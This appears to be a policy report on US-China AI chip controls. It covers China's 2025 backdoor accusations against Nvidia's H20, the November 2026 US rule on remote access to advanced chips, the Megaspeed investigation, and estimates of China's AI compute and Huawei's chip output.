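By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The notices did not ban the chip, but they discouraged its use most strongly for government and national security work. In some notices, officials asked companies why they bought H20s rather than Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems. The last question suggests that the authorities were still looking for evidence two weeks after the CAC made its accusation.

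Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the CAC then informally told the largest technology companies to stop placing new H20 orders until a national security review was complete. China's economic planning agency asked companies to avoid Nvidia's chips altogether. Officials had reportedly taken offence at the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". His remark seems to have intensified a campaign against the H20 that was already under way.

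In mid-September the CAC also told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can run AI, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The *Financial Times* first reported that the order covered all Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Days before the order, Beijing had found Nvidia in breach of China's antitrust law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed, but that the two countries had "larger agendas to work out".

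### Four functions the dispute ran together

The CAC wrote of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" as if they were one problem, and added tracking and shutdown to the same complaint. These are four separate issues, each with different evidence.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a product that an attacker can exploit. Spectre and Meltdown, which affected ordinary computer processors, are well-known examples. The H20 and its drivers and firmware are complex enough that they probably have some vulnerabilities, and Nvidia issues patches for its products. But the CAC did not identify a particular flaw in the H20, and a flaw alone would not show that Nvidia or the US government had planted it.

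Telemetry is information a device reports about its own condition, such as its temperature, workload or errors. Nvidia openly offers monitoring software and says it runs with the customer's knowledge and consent. Beijing suspected the H20 of hidden reporting. A data-centre operator can partly check for this because the data has to leave through the operator's network, and the Ministry of State Security had advised organisations to watch for abnormal traffic. Chinese companies had been running H20s for well over a year by the time of the summons, yet the CAC cited no suspicious traffic. However, monitoring traffic would not reveal a channel that sent nothing until someone activated it.

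The CAC came closest to being right about location verification. heise online's *“Sophisticated” backdoors* describes the H20 as a slimmed-down version of the H100, and developers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s, so the H20 may have had most of the necessary parts. But in July 2025, Nvidia had not released the software needed to make them a working tracker. By that December, it had privately demonstrated a version of the software. This was an optional update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), and Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell, the generation after the H20's.

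An off-switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip. No public evidence shows that the H20 has one, and the development times Ansari cites for on-chip controls make a finished one less likely. Yuyuan Tantian's point about updates is harder to dismiss, because Nvidia controls the firmware and a future US government could in principle order it to add a shutdown function to chips already in China. A buyer could refuse all updates but would then miss security fixes.

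The CAC does not appear to have published technical findings on any of the four. Nvidia could not have fully disproved the accusation, because no set of documents can prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Inspectors with access to the firmware and designs could have resolved much of the doubt, but there is no public sign that the two sides discussed such an inspection.

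On 13 August, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips to build cases against smugglers. Schneider and Zhang thought this vindicated China's security agencies. The report does support the agencies' view of what American officials were willing to do. But investigators added these trackers to suspicious shipments, and they were not part of the chips' design, so Nvidia could still have been telling the truth about the H20.

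### Security, bargaining or protection

Security officials in Beijing had some reason to worry, though more about the future than about the chips already installed. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) reports, citing people close to the CAC, that the agency feared the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely and wanted to warn American chipmakers. The August notices were strictest about government and security work, which is consistent with that fear, and China had earlier placed similar restrictions on Tesla cars and iPhones at sensitive sites. The timing is harder to explain this way, because regulators had let companies buy the H20 since 2023 and objected publicly only after Washington allowed sales to resume.

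Chen himself saw the summons as political signalling. It came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm, and he thought it let Beijing pose as a buyer that could walk away while sales continued. Disparaging the chip also helped China diplomatically. American officials had presented the H20's return as part of a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets, but China would owe nothing in exchange for chips it did not want, and its commerce ministry denied having asked for the H20's return. Schneider and Zhang add that a security scare could push Nvidia to lobby against tracking bills in Washington, and Nvidia did publish a post against kill switches within days. However, Chen also predicted that H20 sales would remain strong, and new orders soon halted, which is evidence against his explanation.

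The protection of Chinese chipmakers explains more of the sequence of events. Officials had urged companies to choose domestic chips over the H20 as early as September 2024, ten months before the summons, and had introduced energy standards that the H20 did not meet. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued that Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to guarantee Huawei enough customers for everything it could make, while still letting companies buy H20s to cover the rest of their needs. That would explain why officials issued stern warnings but no ban. The September 2025 order also supports this explanation, because it covered a chip that the CAC had made no public accusations about.

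These motives can coexist, since the security ministry, the industrial planners and the diplomats each had something to gain. Beijing's interest in protecting domestic chipmakers best explains why it discouraged purchases, while the American proposals to track chips best explain why it cited backdoors as the reason.

### Do one-sided controls drive buyers away?

Many people drew a wider lesson from the episode: if one government alone can operate a control inside a chip, the other has a reason to refuse the chip. The logic can be put in numbers. Suppose that, for the same money, a Chinese company can buy an American cluster worth 100 units over its lifetime or a domestic one worth 60. Beijing thinks a remote shutdown would cost China 200, because it would probably come during a crisis. If *p* is the probability of a shutdown, the American cluster is worth

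100 − 200 × *p*

to the country, which falls below 60 once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. If Chinese chips improve until the domestic cluster is worth 90, a probability above 5 per cent is enough. The same off-switch therefore becomes a stronger reason to refuse American hardware as the alternatives get better.

If the company itself would lose only the 100 units the cluster is worth in a shutdown, it would keep buying until the probability of a shutdown reached 40 per cent. This may be part of the reason Alibaba and Tencent still wanted H20s while officials were telling them to avoid them.

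The argument is much stronger for an off-switch than for tracking. Washington had approved the H20 for sale in China, so a location check would only have confirmed that the chip was where its licence allowed. The Chinese military might still object to revealing where its data centres are, but an ordinary cloud company would lose little. It might fear that tracking would lead to an off-switch, and American politicians had given it reason to by discussing the two together.

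The main objection to blaming the Chip Security Act is that China would have moved away from US chips anyway. It was funding domestic chips long before anyone proposed the act, and it restricted Micron's memory chips in 2023, when there was no tracking bill. Chen expected Beijing to pursue self-reliance whatever happened to the H20. Washington had also shown in April 2025 that it could abruptly stop Nvidia's sales to China with an export rule, even if the chips had no off-switch. Lutnick's comments about addiction made Chinese dependence on US technology sound like Washington's goal.

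This reply is largely right about China. If Congress had dropped every tracking proposal in June 2025, Beijing would probably still have steered buyers towards Huawei, though it would have needed another justification. The H20 dispute is therefore weak evidence that controls cause buyers to leave, even if controls do give them an incentive to. A country with no chip industry to protect would be a better test, because protectionism could not explain a decision to buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead of tracked Nvidia chips.

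## Can US rules reach Chinese companies' computing abroad?

Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without owning them. ByteDance, which created TikTok, can rent servers in Malaysia and operate them from Beijing, and for years US export law barely restricted such arrangements. A Commerce Department rule on remote access, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires chip suppliers to find out who rents from the data centres they sell to. If the department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rule, the US government could for the first time regularly learn who uses US-designed chips abroad.

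### Why renting was not exporting

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that change hands or cross borders. A company may need a licence to ship a chip out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a country. When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is, and the customer sends code and data over the internet and receives the results. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service fell outside export regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

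The October 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies that take delivery abroad applies to chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS's example is a Chinese cloud provider located abroad. But the text did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company such as Alibaba. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon moved up the list of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but Chinese companies could also rent them, which appeared to be legal.

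ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that overseas rental supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train leading models, it puts the share at about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it put the overall share at more than a third.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

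In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal, and President Trump then revoked the executive order on which the AI reporting requirement was based. No final rule appears to have followed. Unlike the November 2026 rule, the proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting computing from an American provider in Virginia.

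The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models as well as chips. The weight controls mattered for rented computing because a customer that trains a model abroad usually wants to take it home. BIS never enforced the rule.

In May 2025 BIS instead issued a narrower warning that supplying chips to cloud providers training models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A supplier could still conclude that a shopping assistant or a chatbot posed no such risk.

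In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which the 2023 rule already covered because of their parent companies. On 4 June China's Commerce Ministry condemned a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry, probably referring to this guidance, according to *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese companies' renting of computing from firms with no Chinese parent remained a separate problem.

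Congress had also been working on that problem. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to cloud access, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The Senate had not passed it by November, when the administration issued its own rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), although BIS has to enforce it.

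### The threshold in the November rule

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

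A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Each H100 counts for 15,832 toward the limit of 12 million, so 758 of them exceed it. According to National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips also exceed it.

This is a low threshold. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed (half its 8-bit peak) would take about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. It would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest training cap among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Because a cluster of this size draws less than a megawatt, it would be hard to find by satellite, but customer records could reveal it.

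BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as if they were one facility, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting 1,500 H100s between two connected buildings. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators without triggering the rule, but using them all for one training run would probably make the sites linked.

### Who must check whom

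Suppose a server maker wants to sell 5,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. It must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to show them to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

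The checks also extend to customers' customers. For example, a supplier would need a licence if it had reason to know that a Singaporean start-up was renting the servers to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

If the Japanese data centre later rents computing above the threshold to Chinese companies, it needs its own licence, even for chips it installed years earlier, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

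BIS also claims that the 2023 rule has always covered some renting. On its reading, suppliers needed a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing. The two tests catch different cases:

- A data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 3,000 to Alibaba. The new threshold applies, but the 50 per cent test does not.
- A data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to Alibaba. The 50 per cent test applies, but the new threshold does not.

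BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves. The reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that computing services were not exports, or with its support for a bill to give it power over them. WilmerHale questions whether existing law authorises every part of the new rule, and an operator challenging that rule in court could cite both the advice and BIS's support for the bill.

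### Exemptions and the five countries

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent chips in Virginia without triggering it, though ChinaTalk expects the government to address this.

The rule also exempts computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad interpretation could create a very large loophole. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk says this is probably ByteDance, which needs recommender systems for its videos but also builds advanced AI models. The same chips can do both kinds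 of work, so BIS could not tell from the customer's name whether the exemption applied.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type and number of chips. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS can add countries to the list, and it may consider import restrictions or other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500.

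These reports could help BIS build the chip register that the Chip Security Act leaves optional. The exemption for American recipients removes only the licence requirement based on destination, so an American cloud in Malaysia still needs a licence if it rents more than the threshold amount of computing to Chinese companies.

The AI Overwatch Act, a House bill that Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would also favour American operators. Its best-known provision would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China, much as it reviews arms sales. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, that the Senate was considering its own proposals for congressional review in November. As introduced, the House bill would also let approved American companies ship chips to their data centres in other countries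 without individual licences if they met security and ownership conditions. Such an exemption would increase the amount of foreign computing run by companies that Washington can question directly, but officials could not tell from an operator's nationality alone who its customers were.

### Where Chinese clouds operate abroad

Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud both offer computing from Southeast Asia, Japan, Germany and the United States, among other places. Huawei Cloud has concentrated on Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. ByteDance sells cloud services abroad under the name BytePlus and stores TikTok's European data partly in Ireland and Norway. The companies' lists of cloud regions show where customers can rent a server, but not how many AI chips are there or who designed them.

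Much of the advanced AI computing that Chinese companies use abroad appears to be in other companies' data centres. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres the third. Most of the rest is at a site belonging to the American company Oracle on the Indonesian island of Batam. The tenants' identities are partly guesswork, and Epoch's data may miss smaller sites.

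The Singaporean cloud company Aolani rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, and the Dubai-based operator Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. American clouds have had Chinese customers too. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google. Oracle had reportedly planned to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but cancelled the deal in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns.

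ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would provide nearly as much computing as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad in total. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

Huawei is more likely to use its own chips abroad, because US trade restrictions since 2019 have made it hard for the company to buy American ones. The number of Ascend chips it has in foreign data centres is not public.

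### Four ways to compute abroad

What Washington can learn about computing abroad depends on both who runs the cloud and who designed its chips.

| Arrangement | US duty | Who holds the customer records | What Washington could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud abroad with a Chinese customer | Licence above 12 million TPP; monthly reports on shipments to the five countries | The US cloud | Who the customer is and how much it rents, using legal orders if necessary |
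| Third-country cloud with US-designed chips | Licence above 12 million TPP; licence for shipments to the five countries | The foreign cloud, which must share its checks with the chip supplier | Who the customer is, if the cloud answers honestly |
| Chinese cloud abroad with US-designed chips | Licence for advanced chips in any quantity since 2023 | The Chinese cloud | What the licence application states, but little about later customers |
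| Chinese cloud abroad with Chinese-designed chips | Possibly the same licences on paper, but no practical way to impose them | The Chinese cloud | Only what the host country, intelligence or outside observers can find |

The May 2025 BIS guidance on Ascend chips makes it legally uncertain whether US rules reach the case in the last row. In practice, that case involves no American supplier that could demand customer records.

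Even a truthful answer from an American cloud provider would mainly show who was renting computing power and how much. That would help BIS apply an export rule, but an agreement limiting large training runs would also require information about what the chips were doing. Billing records showing thousands of chips in use for weeks might suggest a long training run but would not prove one.

A host government can ask for information about all chips on its territory, whoever designed them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia applied this requirement to Ascend chips and shared the results, Washington could learn about the computing in the last row of the table. But Malaysia may not want to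 share them, because it has reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing.

### Megaspeed as a test of enforcement

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing to Chinese customers, shows how long such checks can take. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) released details of the case, an unusual step while it was still open. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing signs of possible chip diversion. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

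These steps show that officials had suspicions, but not that Megaspeed diverted chips. The joint statement announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police found no offence, though investigations continue, The Straits Times reports in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

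The more serious claims come from the press. The *New York Times* reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to the parent. According to an earlier investigation, Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of chips to China. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission for its shipments, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

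If the subsidiary received the chips because Nvidia checked only the parent's name, the ownership checks in the November rule could help prevent a repeat. If Commerce approved the shipments, as Nvidia says, better customer records would have made little difference. More than two years after the investigation began, the public record does not show which explanation is correct, and chips can be moved in much less time than that.

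BIS has had few people to do this work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that only eight export-control officers worked at US embassies worldwide in 2025, and one of them, in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year under the new rule, and ChinaTalk notes that the bureau's processing times have already risen sharply.

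Political support for enforcement is also uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, but returned 11 days later with Trump's backing. ChinaTalk sees his return as a reason to doubt that Commerce will enforce the rule strictly. In its model, for each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops, growth in China's large-scale computing would be set back slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

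Large operators are nevertheless taking the rule seriously. Damac gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027. Companies like these want to keep buying Nvidia chips, so the threat of losing access may influence them even if no one inspects them.

### China's response

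China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of US law outside US territory (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). That objection matters for any later agreement because KYC checks controlled only by Washington look like a sanction to Beijing, which therefore has little reason to help them work.

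A week later, however, China extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient but could still act, according to the Hindustan Times article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Beijing may also have mixed feelings about the rule, which hurts Chinese AI companies that rent Nvidia chips but gives them another reason to buy Chinese ones.

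### Would tighter rules leave Washington seeing less?

If a Chinese company moves from a Malaysian cloud with Nvidia chips to a Chinese cloud with Ascend chips, Washington loses whatever it could have learned from the Malaysian operator's records. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for this to happen on a large scale. Replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad would take about 16 months of Huawei's entire output at its estimated 2026 rate, and customers inside China want those chips too.

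The November rule may also slow the supply of other Chinese-designed chips, because it makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by ChinaTalk. In the longer run, the rule could push Chinese designers towards SMIC, whose production is harder for Washington to count.

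Smuggling is the more immediate risk to US knowledge of where the chips are. Industry officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to avoid US oversight and send their chips to China. Chips in a known building in Johor would then move to unknown addresses. BIS might have ended a legal rental and lost track of the hardware without reducing China's computing at all.

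Before November, however, Washington had little systematic information about the renters. It could request records in an investigation, as it did with Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, but a Malaysian cloud company had no general duty to tell an American supplier who its customers were. The new rule creates that duty and will produce records as long as some customers stay.

How many Chinese customers stay depends largely on how BIS handles licences. If BIS approved some rentals but required operators to report regularly on their customers and computing use, some Chinese demand would stay where it could be monitored. If BIS refused nearly all rentals, it would restrict Chinese AI more but have fewer operators to question. BIS says it will decide case by case, and operators of Southeast Asian data centres with Chinese customers expect licences to be hard to get.

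## How much can outsiders see of Chinese chips and training runs?

The customer records created by the November rule cover rented chips in places like Johor. For chips inside China, outsiders have to rely on company accounts, factory capacity, satellite images and whatever developers choose to publish. Outsiders can use these sources to estimate roughly how much computing power China has, but they learn much less about where the chips are or what the chips are being used to train.

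### Counting US-designed chips

Nvidia does not publish how many AI chips each customer buys, so researchers start from its revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing a chipmaker's revenue by average chip prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then assigning them to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For example, Nvidia has said that slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in one recent quarter came from its five largest cloud customers, and analysts have estimated how much of that came from Microsoft, Meta and the others.

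Sales to China are easier to isolate, because US export rules led Nvidia and AMD to make special chips for the Chinese market. AMD disclosed that it sold $390 million worth of one such chip, the MI308X, to China in 2025. At about $12,000 each, that is about 32,500 chips, or about 21,500 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents.

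Outsiders can use power figures to check estimates of how many chips some American companies own. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates from the mix of chips Nvidia was selling that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on the computing power per megawatt at a Texas data centre used by OpenAI, gives 734,000. Epoch has no such estimates for individual Chinese companies and groups all their chips under "China".

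Revenue figures also include chips that are not yet in use, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server maker.

### How much of the world's stock has a known owner?

Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to named companies. Of the rest, Chinese customers hold 1.12 million, and smaller known companies and unknown owners together hold 3.36 million. Epoch has also identified data centres that house 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips, though it looked only for large sites.

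Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips. The difference matters to anyone searching for missing hardware, because a million H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s or nearly 3 million of Huawei's older Ascend 910Bs.

The total is also uncertain and out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), an April correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch had counted by mistake because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from those of unnamed owners. The error was in data about an American company and was nearly as large as the whole stock attributed to China. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the entire stock in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

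The Chinese figure of 1.12 million is a minimum. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5 per cent of world capacity, but excludes smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and chips from every Chinese designer except Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others.

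ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were inside China, including smuggled chips, and that about another million were rented abroad. That made a total of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, but both relied heavily on guesswork, and the first analyst is confident only of the order of magnitude.

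A reader's comment under the first ChinaTalk article cites a speech, published on the website of China's National Data Administration, that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

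### Counting Huawei's chips

The revenue method is harder to use for Huawei, so researchers estimate how many processor dies and how much memory its suppliers can make. Whichever is scarcer limits the number of finished chips.

For the dies, the main unknown is yield, the share that work. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950, and each chip needs two. Suppose SMIC gave Huawei 10,000 wafers a month and half the dies worked. Huawei could then make

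10,000 × 12 × 140 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 4.2 million chips a year.

The total would fall to about 1.7 million if only one die in five worked, the yield that Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes for another Chinese designer. SMIC probably has enough wafers for either case, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

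Memory supply puts a lower cap on Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025. It assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's output and that a chip is finished five months after its wafer is started. On these assumptions, Huawei would have enough memory for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, including memory from a smaller supplier, XMC. If Huawei got only half of CXMT's output, the same method would give about 170,000.

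The other chips in Epoch's total of 1.5 million for 2026 use either slower memory, as 750,000 Ascend 950PRs do, or foreign memory.

### The dispute over Huawei's output

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. In December McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, gave central estimates for Huawei of 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. McGuire also tested a case he considered aggressive, with 800,000 and 2 million chips in those years.

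US officials deciding whether to allow H200 sales reportedly reached a much higher number, concluding that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. That claim comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs that year, and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

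The table gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, using about 0.77 for each 910C and 0.5 for each 950. For "a few million", the table uses 3 million.

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's plan for the 910C alone, reported by Bloomberg | 600,000 | 460,000 |
| McGuire, central case | 1 million | 640,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 1.3 million |
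| US officials, reported by Bloomberg | about 3 million | 2.3 million |

Estimates disagree partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000–300,000 finished chips, because of a memory shortage. A forecast based on dies could therefore be several times higher than one based on finished chips, even if both analysts agreed on how much the factories could produce.

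The officials' estimate supported the case for selling H200s to China, on the grounds that Huawei was already catching up, while McGuire argued against those sales. Huawei's output so far seems to have exceeded the early low estimates. Epoch now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's aggressive case, although Epoch's figure may include the weaker 910B and McGuire's covers only the 910C.

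For 2026, Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is the most useful because readers can check each assumption about memory. A *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* gives the same figure, but the two are not fully independent because both include a reported Huawei plan to make 750,000 950-series chips.

Huawei has published one figure that outsiders can compare with these. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said that over 1,000 "super-nodes" of Ascend 910Cs were in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each contains 384 chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system does, that makes more than 384,000 chips. This total is compatible with Epoch's estimates, but nobody outside Huawei appears to have confirmed Wang's count.

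### How much of China's stock could tracking cover?

US chip tracking could cover at most the US-designed part of China's stock. The next table combines ChinaTalk's estimates, which run roughly to the end of 2025, into a low, central and high case for that part. The high case uses 1.6 million smuggled chips, the upper end of the range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). All quantities are H100-equivalents inside China.

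| | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-designed, legally imported | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| US-designed, smuggled | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Chinese-designed | 1,100,000 | 904,000 | 560,000 |
| US-designed share of total | 35% | 50% | 79% |
| Legally imported share of total | 23% | 25% | 21% |

The low and high cases are unlikely, because each requires several estimates to be wrong in the same direction. Even between these extremes, the last row barely changes. Holders of smuggled chips would not answer a tracking signal, so tracking could realistically cover only the legally imported chips, and only if their owners chose to install the software. Those chips are between a fifth and a quarter of the stock.

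The US-designed share is probably falling. Adding only Huawei's estimated 2026 output to the central case reduces the share from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November, the share would rise back to about 46 per cent. Both figures leave out this year's smuggling, the H200s already delivered and the output of other Chinese designers. They still show that Chinese import decisions affect the potential reach of US tracking about as much as American law does.

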